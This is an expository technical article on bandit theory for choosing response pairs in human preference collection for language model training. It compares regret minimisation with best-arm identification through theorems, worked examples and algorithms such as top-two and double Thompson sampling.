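# Regret minimisation and best-arm identification in collecting human preference feedback

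## Two goals when people compare responses

Regret minimisation and best-arm identification are two goals for a procedure that learns by trying options. Regret minimisation counts every trial, so each poor option tried adds to the regret, whereas best-arm identification counts only the recommendation at the end. Both ideas come from the study of bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the name with a gambler who faces several levers, each with its own unknown payout, and has to divide her pulls between the lever that has paid best so far and levers she has hardly tried.

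The same problem comes up when people train a language model by comparing its answers. Someone has to decide which two answers to show a person, and that decision affects both what the person has to read and what the model can learn from their preference.

### The collection loop

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In most pipelines it then learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and there is rarely a single correct answer for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so a further stage of training uses their comparisons.

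Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt, from a user or a prepared list. The language model generates candidate responses, perhaps two, perhaps twenty. A selection rule picks two of them, called the response pair, and a person chooses the better one. The prompt, the winner and the loser go into the dataset, and the developers update the model, sometimes immediately but more often after a large batch. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One model's response was "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and included advice to check a recent source.

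Most working systems hardly have a selection rule. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which developers draw prompts at random from a pool, generate two responses to each, and send all the pairs to a human labeller. A more deliberate rule needs some estimate of how good each candidate is.

### Rewards behind the choices

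A reward model supplies that estimate. It takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Nobody observes such scores directly, because people only report which of two responses they like better. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x, responses y₁ and y₂, and a reward function r, it assumes that

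P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They can learn only differences in reward this way, because adding 10 to the reward of every response would leave every predicted choice the same.

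This assumption is strong. Since each response has one score, preferences can never run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) that a population can have circular preferences even when no individual in it does. Annotators also differ in expertise, attention and values, but the basic model treats them all as one person. Much of the theory still uses the Bradley-Terry model, partly because a single score makes "the best response" well defined.

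The policy is the language model that produces the responses. Formally, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning can improve the policy by shifting it towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model, making the chosen ones more probable relative to the rejected ones. A reward model can still be useful with DPO for picking the pairs of responses.

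### What each response pair costs

Bandit researchers call this problem a contextual dueling bandit. In each round, the learner (the program that makes the selections) receives a context, picks two options and observes only which one wins. Dudík and colleagues added context to the dueling bandit that Yisong Yue and colleagues posed in 2009. Dudík's group was motivated by web search, where the context is the information available about the query and the user, and the options are rival rankings of the results. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the framework to language models, where the prompt is the context and the responses are the options, or "arms".

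Regret measures how far the options on show fall short of the best one available. If y* is the best response to prompt x, the regret of a round is

r(x, y*) − [r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂)] / 2,

that is, the best reward minus the average reward of the two responses shown. Cumulative regret is the sum of this quantity over all rounds. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use the same measure. They note that it is equivalent, up to constant factors and for rewards within a fixed range, to an older definition based on how often the best option would beat each of the two.

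Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 0. The learner does not know these rewards.

| Pair shown | Average reward | Regret | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| A and B | 1.9 | 0.1 | 55% |
| A and C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| B and C | 0.9 | 1.1 | 86% |

A person who sees A and B gets two good answers and is almost equally likely to prefer either one. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains that the closer a win rate is to one half, the harder it is to tell which option is better from a limited number of comparisons. Here it would take roughly 270 independent votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of favouring A over B. Three votes are enough to separate A from C with the same reliability, but each of those comparisons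 shows somebody a bad answer.

Showing A twice has zero regret but gives no information about A's reward, because under the Bradley-Terry model each copy has a 50% chance of being preferred whatever that reward is. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, a learner that compares the best option with itself has stopped gathering information and committed to that option.

In practice the two responses usually have to differ, which makes A and B the best available pair and 0.1 the lowest achievable regret. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies a system that must show each user two distinct personas. It uses "strong" regret, which is based on the worse of the two options instead of the average, so showing A and B would give a regret of 0.2. Even a system with perfect knowledge of the user would have regret equal to the gap between the best and second-best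 personas in every round, so the paper subtracts this minimum and studies only the excess.

A learner still has reason to show C at first. Before anyone has compared the three responses, C might be the best, and showing it is the only direct way to find out.

### Judging only the final recommendation

Simple regret does not include losses during the trials. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) defines it as the expected reward of the best option minus that of the option the learner recommends when it stops. In the example, simple regret is 0 if the learner recommends A, 0.2 if it recommends B and 2.0 if it recommends C.

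The two measures can rank the same learners in opposite orders. Suppose one learner shows each of the three mixed pairs 100 times over 300 rounds. Its cumulative regret is 220, and if the votes lead it to recommend A, its simple regret is zero. Another learner settles on B at once and shows B twice in every round. Its cumulative regret is 60, since each round adds 0.2, but it recommends B and ends with a simple regret of 0.2.

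With a language model, the recommendation is a whole policy, so the shortfall has to be measured across many prompts. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use the expected difference in reward between the best policy and the learned policy. Das and colleagues use the largest shortfall on any prompt. This standard is much harsher, because a policy that does well everywhere else can still score badly because of one neglected prompt.

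Best-arm identification, strictly defined, asks whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, break a strategy for it into a sampling rule that decides what to try next, a stopping rule that ends the trials, and a recommendation rule that names the winner. The problem comes in two versions:

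- With a fixed budget, the number of trials is set in advance, and the aim is to make a wrong recommendation as improbable as possible.
- With fixed confidence, the tolerated chance of error is set in advance, say 5%, and the aim is to get there with as few trials as possible on average.

A team that has paid for 50,000 comparisons faces the fixed-budget problem, while one that can keep buying comparisons until it is sure enough faces the fixed-confidence problem.

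In the example, recommending either B or C instead of A is a failure. Bubeck and colleagues object that this right-or-wrong criterion ignores how close the recommended option is to the best one, which simple regret measures. The objection seems especially apt for language models, which can produce many nearly equivalent answers to one prompt. It would be odd to collect hundreds of votes to separate A from B when nobody would much mind getting either. One common relaxation, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe, accepts any option within a small margin of the best.

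Writers on language models tend to use the term "best-arm identification" loosely. Liu, Chen and colleagues use it for any setting where the learned policy is judged by its average performance, is tested separately from data collection, and should be learned from as few comparisons as possible. This is closer to minimising simple regret than to identifying a single best arm.

### Live users and paid annotators

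The appropriate goal depends on who is harmed by a bad option. Bubeck and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of product testing. In a trial for a severe disease, a wrong treatment harms the patient who receives it, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company can test several formulas for a cream before selling any of them, so only the quality of the one it finally sells matters.

Liu, Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. In one of their two settings, a deployed assistant learns from its own users. They reproduce a ChatGPT screen that gives a user two answers to a request for help with a script and asks the user to choose between them. The user wants a working script, so both answers should be good, and the goal is low cumulative regret. In the other setting, developers pay annotators to compare responses, and they want a good model while spending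 as little as possible on labelling. A poor response does no harm there, as long as the comparison helps to train the policy. Each comparison costs the same whatever responses it contains, and the theory of best-arm identification also counts all comparisons equally.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that alignment as a whole belongs with the second kind of goal, because people usually evaluate the finished system rather than its behaviour while it was learning, and because developers typically collect preferences in fixed batches. This is a fair description of contract annotation, but it fits a chatbot that shows experimental answers to paying customers less well.

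Liu, Chen and colleagues measure success at the two goals with two win rates against a set of reference responses, using a strong reward model in place of a human judge. Online performance is the average win rate of the responses shown while feedback is being collected. For offline performance, they periodically have the latest policy answer a fixed set of held-out prompts and score those answers. Both win rates are proxies for regret, since they measure how often a response beats the reference, not how far it falls short of the best possible response.

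Offline performance is how well a policy does in a test separate from the collection of feedback. Even a policy that learns from new comparisons at every step has an offline performance. Machine-learning researchers, including Liu, Chen and colleagues, also use "offline" in a different sense, to describe training on a fixed dataset with no new comparisons.

### Thompson sampling

A learner designed to keep cumulative regret low still has to explore, because it cannot show good options until it has found them. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for medical trials, is one of the oldest methods for balancing exploration with showing good options. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes the aim as getting the best outcomes for patients while learning which treatment was best.

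In its basic form, the method picks one option at a time. The learner keeps a probability distribution over how good each option is, given the results so far. It draws a random value for each option from that distribution and picks the option with the highest value. Then it observes the result, updates the distribution and draws again.

Russo and colleagues describe a learner choosing among three actions that either succeed or fail. It has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 only five times, with two successes. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the best estimate, would choose action 1 more or less for ever and never find out whether action 3 is better. Adding occasional random choices helps, but those choices try action 2, which is almost certainly worse than action 1, as often as action 3, about which very little is known.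 Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one. Here those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Thompson sampling therefore explores actions that might still prove to be the best, and it explores less as evidence accumulates.

For a language model, the random draw is an entire reward function, and the learner shows the response that scores highest under it. Exact draws are infeasible with reward models of this size, so Liu, Chen and colleagues approximate them by training an ensemble of reward models on the same data and picking one at random. This gives the first of the two responses that a person compares. The second can come from another draw, which tends to produce another good answer, or from a search for the response whose comparison with the first is hardest to predict using the ensemble.

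## Theorems on single choices: why low regret can slow identification

The two goals are easiest to compare in an ordinary bandit, where the learner tries one option at a time and observes a noisy reward for it. A rule that keeps cumulative regret low soon stops trying options that look poor, so it collects little data on them. If the best option happens to give low rewards at first, the learner may take a long time to identify it. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the lower the cumulative regret a learner guarantees, the higher its simple regret must be on some problems.

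### The theorem and its proof

Each trial in the theorem either succeeds or fails, and each option has its own unknown success rate. Let ε(n) be some function of the number of trials n, such as ln n or √n. Suppose the learner comes with a guarantee: for any success rates, its expected cumulative regret after n trials is at most C·ε(n), where the constant C may depend on the rates. Now take any three or more options whose success rates are all different and all below 1. Then there is a constant D, and an order in which to present the options, such that

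expected simple regret after n trials ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best success rates. This holds however the learner turns its data into a recommendation.

The order of the options matters because a learner can be right by luck. A learner that always picks the first option has no regret when the best option happens to come first. The theorem therefore guarantees only that low regret slows identification for some ordering of the same options.

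The proof is about a run of bad luck. Call the best, second-best and worst success rates p, q and s, and suppose that the best option has failed on every trial so far. The learner's data then look just as they would in another problem, where this option can never succeed. In that other problem the option with rate q is the best, so each trial of the hopeless option costs q. The guarantee covers that problem too, so the learner can try the option only about C·ε(n)/q times on average. A good option that gets so few trials has a fair chance of failing on all of them. In the original problem, that chance is at least

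(1 − p)^(C·ε(n)/q).

If p were 1, the option could never fail, which is why the theorem excludes that case.

Now suppose the worst option has also failed every time. A similar argument puts the chance of that at no less than (1 − s)^(C·ε(n)/(q − s)). The learner has two options with nothing but failures, and one of them is the best option available. If the two changed places, the data would look the same. So, averaged over both arrangements, the learner recommends the best option at most half the time, and each mistake costs at least Δ. Multiplying these pieces together gives

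(Δ/2) · [(1 − s)^(C/(q − s)) · (1 − p)^(C/q)]^ε(n),

which is the bound in the theorem, with D standing for the logarithms of the terms in the bracket.

### Polynomial and exponential rates

T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that the cumulative regret of a consistently good learner must grow at least as fast as ln n. Many well-known rules achieve this rate. Putting ε(n) = ln n into the theorem gives e^(−D·ln n) = n^(−D), so the simple regret of such a rule can shrink only polynomially in n.

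Uniform sampling, which gives each of K options n/K trials and then recommends the one with the best average, does much better in the long run. Bubeck and colleagues bound its expected simple regret by the sum, over the inferior options, of Δᵢ·e^(−Δᵢ²·n/K), where Δᵢ is the gap between option i and the best. This bound shrinks exponentially in n. If an error shrinking at that rate is one in a thousand, doubling n brings it to roughly one in a million, whereas an error that falls as n^(−2) would drop only to one in four thousand. Cumulative regret never exceeds n when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to every rule with ε(n) = n, and no rule can improve on an exponential rate.

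A learner that accepts more cumulative regret can get a bound on simple regret that falls as a higher power of n, the number of rounds. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average reward and tries the option with the highest total. A parameter α sets the size of the margin. Raising α makes the learner explore more, so the bound on cumulative regret rises in proportion. If the learner recommends the option it has tried most, the bound on simple regret falls roughly as n^(−2(α − 1)), which is faster for larger α.

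Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?*, find the same kind of rate for a different algorithm, one that keeps regret low whether rewards are random or chosen by an adversary. With a small learning rate, the chance that its estimates favour the wrong option after t rounds falls at close to t^(−2), and they prove that the exponent cannot be much better. Ten times as many rounds therefore cut the error about a hundredfold. They also point out that constants matter more here than regret theory would suggest. If a rule's regret grows as c·ln t, the best exponent it can achieve is roughly proportional to c, so halving the regret can halve the exponent of the error.

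Low cumulative regret still guarantees a decent recommendation. If the learner picks one of its n past trials uniformly at random and recommends the option used in that trial, its expected simple regret is exactly Rₙ/n, where Rₙ is the expected cumulative regret. When Rₙ is logarithmic in n, the expected simple regret is proportional to ln(n)/n, which goes to zero, but slowly.

### Ten options and a limited budget

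The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and a real budget may be too small for that to matter. Suppose that, of ten options, the runner-up is 0.1 worse than the best and the other eight are 0.5 worse. Each observed reward has noise with a variance of 1. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the learner already knows the best option's average reward, so the only question is whether the runner-up's observed average will exceed it by chance. After m trials of the runner-up, the probability of that is at most e^(−mΔ²/2), with Δ = 0.1.

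Uniform sampling gives the runner-up a tenth of all trials. For noise of this kind, the Lai–Robbins formula implies that a rule with the lowest possible regret tries an inferior option about 2·ln(n)/Δ² times. Substituting that number into the error bound gives exactly 1/n.

| Total trials | Rule | Trials of the runner-up | Cumulative regret | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Uniform | 1,000 | 4,100 | 0.0067 |
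| 10,000 | Low regret | 1,842 | 479 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | Uniform | 10,000 | 41,000 | 2 × 10^(−22) |
| 100,000 | Low regret | 2,303 | 599 | 0.00001 |

With 10,000 trials, the low-regret rule is better on both measures. Uniform sampling uses 8,000 trials on options that a few dozen trials each would nearly rule out. The low-regret rule uses some of those trials on the runner-up, which is harder to tell apart from the best option. With 100,000 trials, uniform sampling has the smaller error. The two bounds cross at just under 20,000 trials, where n/2,000 equals ln n.

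The simplifications mostly favour uniform sampling. It tries the best option only 1,000 times out of 10,000, so it benefits more from the assumption that this option's average is known. If the learner has to estimate that average, the uniform bound rises from 0.0067 to about 0.08, and the low-regret bound rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0006. Including the eight weak options raises the low-regret rule's total chance of error at most ninefold, which also leaves the order of the two rules unchanged at 10,000 trials. One simplification favours the low-regret rule, because the calculation fixes in advance how many times each option is tried. A real low-regret rule decides as it goes, and may abandon a good option after a few bad results, as in the proof of the theorem.

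The reversal at 100,000 trials probably matters little in practice. An error of one in 100,000 is already negligible for most purposes, and uniform sampling incurs about 70 times as much regret to reduce it further.

Bubeck and colleagues reached a similar view from their bounds and simulations. They simulated two problems with 20 options each, averaging over 10,000 runs. With few trials, up to about 80 in one of the problems, the results were unclear. With a moderate number, UCB gave better recommendations than uniform sampling. Recommending the option with the best average also worked better in practice than recommending the one tried most often. The simulations did not reach the number of trials at which uniform sampling overtakes UCB. With that many trials, simple regret is usually tiny, sometimes too small for the computer to represent, and they advise reading their theorem as a statement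 about what happens as the number of trials grows without bound.

The contrast nearly disappears on the hardest problem for a given budget. There, Bubeck and colleagues bound the simple regret of both rules by roughly √(K/n), apart from logarithmic factors, and no rule can do substantially better. The gaps between options in such problems are so small that the learner cannot reliably identify the best one in n trials, however it allocates them.

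### Top-two Thompson sampling

In the ten-option example, a rule for best-arm identification should, like the low-regret rule, run few trials on the eight weak options, but it should also keep testing the runner-up. In the long run, plain Thompson sampling tests the runner-up too rarely, because it chooses each option with the current probability that the option is best. When one option has a 95% probability of being best, the others get only about one trial in 20, and at 99% only one in 100, although those are the trials that could settle the remaining doubt.

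Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proposes a small change called top-two Thompson sampling. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner makes an ordinary Thompson draw. The option with the highest draw is the leader.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability β, often one half. On heads, it tries the leader.
3. On tails, it draws again, as many times as necessary, until a different option comes out highest. It tries this option, the challenger.
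4. It observes the reward, updates its beliefs and starts the next round.

The learner tries one option per round. Once it is nearly sure which option is best, that option is almost always the leader and receives a share β of the trials. The rest go to the other options as challengers. A clearly weak option almost never has the highest draw, so it gets few trials. If a plausible option has had too few trials, the learner stays uncertain about it, and that option becomes the challenger more often. As a result, the evidence against each inferior option grows at about the same rate.

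Russo tested the rule on five options with success rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and counted the trials needed to reach a given level of confidence. Plain Thompson sampling reached low levels about as quickly as the top-two version, but it needed over 60% more trials to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%. Uniform sampling needed more than twice as many trials as the top-two rules. It collected far more evidence against the option with a rate of 0.1, which was easy to rule out, than against the option with a rate of 0.4. With a fair coin, the top-two rules used about half their trials on the best option and most of the others on the second-best.

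The accompanying theorem shows that under top-two Thompson sampling, the total probability that the learner's beliefs assign to options other than the true best shrinks as e^(−Γn) for some positive constant Γ. With the right β, Γ is as large as any rule can make it, and with a fair coin (β = 1/2) it is at least half that large. Under plain Thompson sampling, the probability shrinks only polynomially. The right β depends on the unknown rewards. Russo gives a method for learning it during sampling, but the fair coin is much simpler and did nearly as well in his experiments.

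The theorem describes the learner's beliefs in almost every individual long run, whereas simple regret is an average over runs, which a few very unlucky runs can dominate. According to *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026), Shang and colleagues later bounded the number of trials that top-two Thompson sampling needs to reach a fixed confidence, and Jourdan and Degenne proved bounds that hold without taking a limit for a related rule.

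For the ten options, the long-run shares under a fair coin are 50% for the best option, about 42.5% for the runner-up and just under 1% for each of the others. If 10,000 trials followed those shares, the runner-up would get about 4,250 of them. The simplified error bound would be 6 × 10^(−10), far below the figures for uniform sampling and the low-regret rule, and the cumulative regret would be about 800. But if the learner never stops, half of the trials keep going to inferior options, so after 100,000 trials the cumulative regret would be about 8,000, compared with 599 for the low-regret rule.

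### How much of one goal the other costs

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, put a price on accuracy when the number of trials is fixed. The Pareto frontier is the set of results where a learner can improve on one goal only by doing worse on the other. Consider all problems with K options, rewards between 0 and 1, and a gap of at least Δ between the best option and the rest. If a learner's chance of a wrong recommendation is at most e^(−φ)/4 on every one of these problems, then on some of them its cumulative regret is at least

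φ · (K − 1) / (8Δ).

With ten options and a gap of 0.1, this is 11.25φ. Making the error ten times smaller adds about 2.3 to φ, and so adds about 26 to the regret that the learner must be prepared to accept. The bound gives explicit values for the constants that Bubeck and colleagues left unspecified. It also implies that if the error shrinks exponentially with the number of trials, φ and therefore the worst-case regret must grow in proportion to that number. If regret is logarithmic, φ can grow only logarithmically, so the error falls only polynomially.

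Zhong and colleagues also construct a version of UCB with one adjustable parameter. One setting brings its regret close to the minimum and another does the same for its error, but no setting does both. The setting for low error depends on the gaps between the options, which a learner doesn't normally know beforehand.

In *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2024) find a much milder trade-off when the learner can stop experimenting. An experimenter with a large population of n people tries options on some of them, stops when she has enough evidence, and gives everyone else the option that looks best. Total regret covers the whole population, including the people treated after the experiment. She wants to keep both this regret and the length of the experiment small, and under good rules both grow in proportion to ln n.

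Let β be the share of experimental trials that goes to the best option. Qin and Russo prove that for any β of at least 1/3, some rule keeps the experiment's length within 1/(1 − β) times its minimum and total regret within 1/β times its minimum. Top-two Thompson sampling achieves both bounds when its coin has bias β. With a fair coin (β = 0.5), length and regret are each at most twice their minimum. With β = 0.9, regret is at most about 11% above its minimum, and the experiment is at most ten times as long as the shortest possible.

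These are guarantees for any arrangement of rewards, and the actual cost can be much lower. Applying their formulas to the ten options gives:

| Share β | Length, guaranteed | Length, ten options | Regret, guaranteed | Regret, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most 2 × minimum | 1.01 × minimum | at most 2 × minimum | 1.34 × minimum |
| 0.9 | at most 10 × minimum | 3.3 × minimum | at most 1.11 × minimum | 1.03 × minimum |

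Reducing regret by the last few per cent takes a much longer experiment. As total regret approaches its minimum, the length of the experiment, measured in multiples of ln n, grows without limit. Committing to one option gives up the chance to correct a mistake later, so a learner that wants the lowest possible regret has to keep experimenting. In a simulation with six options and a population of 100 million, Qin and Russo found that moving away from plain Thompson sampling made the experiment much shorter and barely changed total regret.

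The results of Zhong and colleagues and of Qin and Russo seem to disagree because they assume different accuracy requirements. Qin and Russo's stopping rule tolerates an error of about 1/n, which a learner can reach with a number of trials proportional to ln n. Zhong and colleagues study the case where the error must keep shrinking exponentially over the whole budget. In both analyses, regret rises roughly with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Minimising regret therefore conflicts only mildly with being reasonably sure of the best option, and the conflict becomes severe only when someone requires an extremely small error.

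The conflict is worse when the learner must estimate how good every option is, not just find the best one, because it has to keep measuring options it already knows are poor. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) studies this version of the trade-off for learners that choose several options at once, and describes low regret and accurate estimation as inherently misaligned goals.

Qin and Russo say their results apply only when the population is large enough for a better choice to justify the experiment, and the options differ by a detectable amount. When two options are nearly equal, as the best responses to a prompt may be, it can be better to pick one quickly than to run a long experiment to separate them. Their theory also assumes that the learner can choose when to stop. They report that nobody has an equally exact theory for a fixed budget, even when the only aim is to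 find the best option.

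## Theorems on pairwise preferences: what carries over

A pairwise comparison gives the learner less information than the noisy rewards in the theorems on single choices. Keeping regret low still slows identification, but how much depends on how regret is defined and what the learner has to identify.

### Charging for one response or both

Besides average regret and strong regret, which counts only the worse response of a pair, Busa-Fekete and colleagues define weak regret, which counts only the better one. For responses A, B and C, with rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 0, the three measures are:

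| Pair shown | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 55% |
| A and C | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 88% |
| B and C | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 86% |

Weak regret suits a user who reads both answers and uses the better one, such as a programmer who can try two scripts. Strong regret is more appropriate when just reading a bad answer does harm.

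With average or strong regret, the only pair with zero regret is the best option, A, against itself, and that comparison gives no information. In an ordinary bandit, a learner that keeps choosing the best option still learns how good that option is. With weak regret, any pair that includes A has zero regret. Once the learner has found A, it can keep comparing it with B and C indefinitely without adding regret, so regret minimisation and best-arm identification conflict only in the early rounds.

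A system that must show two different responses falls in between. Comparing A and B incurs the least regret and is also the most direct way to determine which of the two is better. But it gives no information about C, so if the learner dismissed C too early, these comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

The limit that Bubeck and colleagues proved for single choices has a simple counterpart for pairwise preferences. Suppose one option is best and a learner keeps expected regret over T rounds to the order of ln T, whatever the win rates. Every informative pair contains at least one inferior option, so comparing it adds at least some fixed amount of regret. The learner can therefore make only on the order of ln T informative comparisons. If no option wins every time, the probability that the learner picks the wrong option after k comparisons can shrink at most exponentially in k. Since k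 is on the order of ln T, this probability can fall only polynomially in T.

As with single choices, finding the best option with moderate accuracy adds little regret. Many methods for dueling bandits first look for the best option and then commit to it. If the learner knows T in advance, it can keep comparing options until the chance of a wrong choice is at most 1/T, and then pair the winner with itself for the remaining rounds. A wrong choice adds at most 1 to the regret per round and has probability at most 1/T, so over at most T rounds mistakes add at most 1 to the expected regret. Busa-Fekete and colleagues remark that methods of this type blur the distinction between regret minimisation and best-arm identification.

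### Condorcet winners and double Thompson sampling

Without a reward for each option, "best" needs a definition. One option beats another if it wins more than half of their comparisons. A Condorcet winner beats every other option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the option with the highest reward is always a Condorcet winner, unless there is a tie for first place. If preferences are cyclic, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there may be no Condorcet winner. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options, so at least one always exists. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are Copeland winners.

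Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, proved regret bounds for double Thompson sampling, which picks each of the two options by its own Thompson draw. With K options and T rounds, the expected cumulative regret is at most of order

- K² log T in general, and
- K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner, and in most practical cases without one.

The general bound allows for the learner having to compare nearly every pair about log T times. With a Condorcet winner, only about K kinds of comparison need that many rounds, and the others need about log log T, which hardly grows. For ten options and a million rounds, the two bounds come to about 1,380 and 400, ignoring constants and terms that do not depend on T. No method can improve on growth of order log T.

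The constants can be large because the number of comparisons needed to separate two options is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance of their win rate from one half. This factor is about 400 for A and B, compared with 7 for A and C. The proof also assumes that no two options are exactly tied, that preferences do not change over time, and that the order in which the options appear makes no difference.

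Wu and Liu measure regret using the share of the other options that each option beats, rather than rewards, so A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. This puts B halfway between A and C, although people like B almost as much as A. The bounds can be adapted to other definitions of regret, because they limit how often the learner makes any inferior comparison.

In one of Wu and Liu's examples, option 1 is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option 50.1% of the time, while option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 but always beats the rest. Thompson sampling alone would keep choosing option 2, so their method adds confidence bounds that eliminate it once there is enough data to conclude that it loses to option 1. They concede that another definition of the winner may be more appropriate here, and a chatbot's users would probably be happier with option 2.

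Wu and Liu also tested double Thompson sampling on problems with five options each, built from Microsoft search data, and averaged the results over 500 runs. When there was a Condorcet winner, it had much lower regret than the existing methods. When three options tied as Copeland winners, one existing method did better, mainly because double Thompson sampling kept exploring all three. A modified version that breaks ties by estimated regret outperformed that method too. Settling on one winner isn't always desirable, and they mention restaurant recommendations as a case where users may prefer variety.

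### New prompts and average performance

These bounds assume that the same K options are available in every round. A language model gets a new prompt almost every time, and each prompt has its own practically unlimited set of responses. Nobody will collect 270 votes on the same two answers to find the better one. Since there is no single arm to find, "best arm" describes the target only loosely.

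The learner has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others, which is possible only if their rewards have something in common. Theorists usually assume a linear reward,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a known list of d numbers describing the prompt and the response, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. Learning θ gives the reward of every response to every prompt, and d takes the place of K in the bounds.

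The target is then a policy whose average shortfall across prompts is small, even if it often narrowly misses the best response.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give one algorithm with a variant for each goal. They work with trajectories, which are whole sequences of actions, such as all of a model's turns in a conversation. Each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

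1. The learner fits θ to all the comparisons so far.
2. It draws random weights from a bell-shaped distribution that is wider in directions where it has less data.
3. It finds a policy that is nearly optimal for those weights.
4. A person compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

The learner centres the distribution on its current estimate of θ to keep regret low, but on zero for pure exploration, so that the draw reflects only uncertainty about θ. The policies it tries during pure exploration can then be very poor, and regret may grow in proportion to T.

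With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the regret-minimising variant has cumulative regret of at most

√(κ d³ T · log³(dT/δ)),

and the final policy of the exploring variant has a shortfall of at most

√(κ d³ · log³(dT/δ) / T).

The factor κ comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, where even a large change in the reward difference barely changes the probability that one trajectory is preferred. If two trajectories can differ in reward by at most 2, κ is about 9.5, but if they can differ by 10, it is about 22,000. Both guarantees assume linear rewards, the Bradley-Terry model and a procedure that can find a nearly optimal policy for any given θ.

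Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two goals need separate variants. Their bounds suggest that the separation matters less than it seems, because the second bound is the first divided by T. Suppose a developer keeps every policy from a run of the regret-minimising variant and picks one at random for each new conversation. The expected shortfall of this mixture is the cumulative regret divided by T, so the mixture also achieves the second bound. Storing thousands of policies would be impractical, and the argument doesn't cover the last policy of the run. Still, these worst-case bounds give no reason to think that pure exploration reaches a good policy sooner. The experiments don't settle the question either, because they tested only regret-minimising variants, on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart.

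Agnihotri and colleagues aim only for a good final policy. In each episode, their method, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, makes two independent draws from its posterior over the rewards and over how actions change the state. It runs the best policy for each draw, and a rater judges which trajectory was better. At the end it recommends the policy that is best under the most probable rewards and dynamics. Top-two Thompson sampling inspired the method, but the two draws need not differ, which makes it look more like double Thompson sampling. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already analysed a closely related method for cumulative regret, which counts every trajectory. Similar ways of choosing pairs can thus have guarantees for either the final policy or cumulative regret.

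For a problem with S possible situations, A actions and H steps per episode, the simple regret of the new method after K episodes is, with high probability, at most of order

√(S² A H³ / K),

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many episodes halve this bound. The guarantee is Bayesian, meaning that it treats the true rewards and dynamics as a random draw from the learner's prior beliefs. It also assumes linear rewards, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, and a positive chance of reaching every situation.

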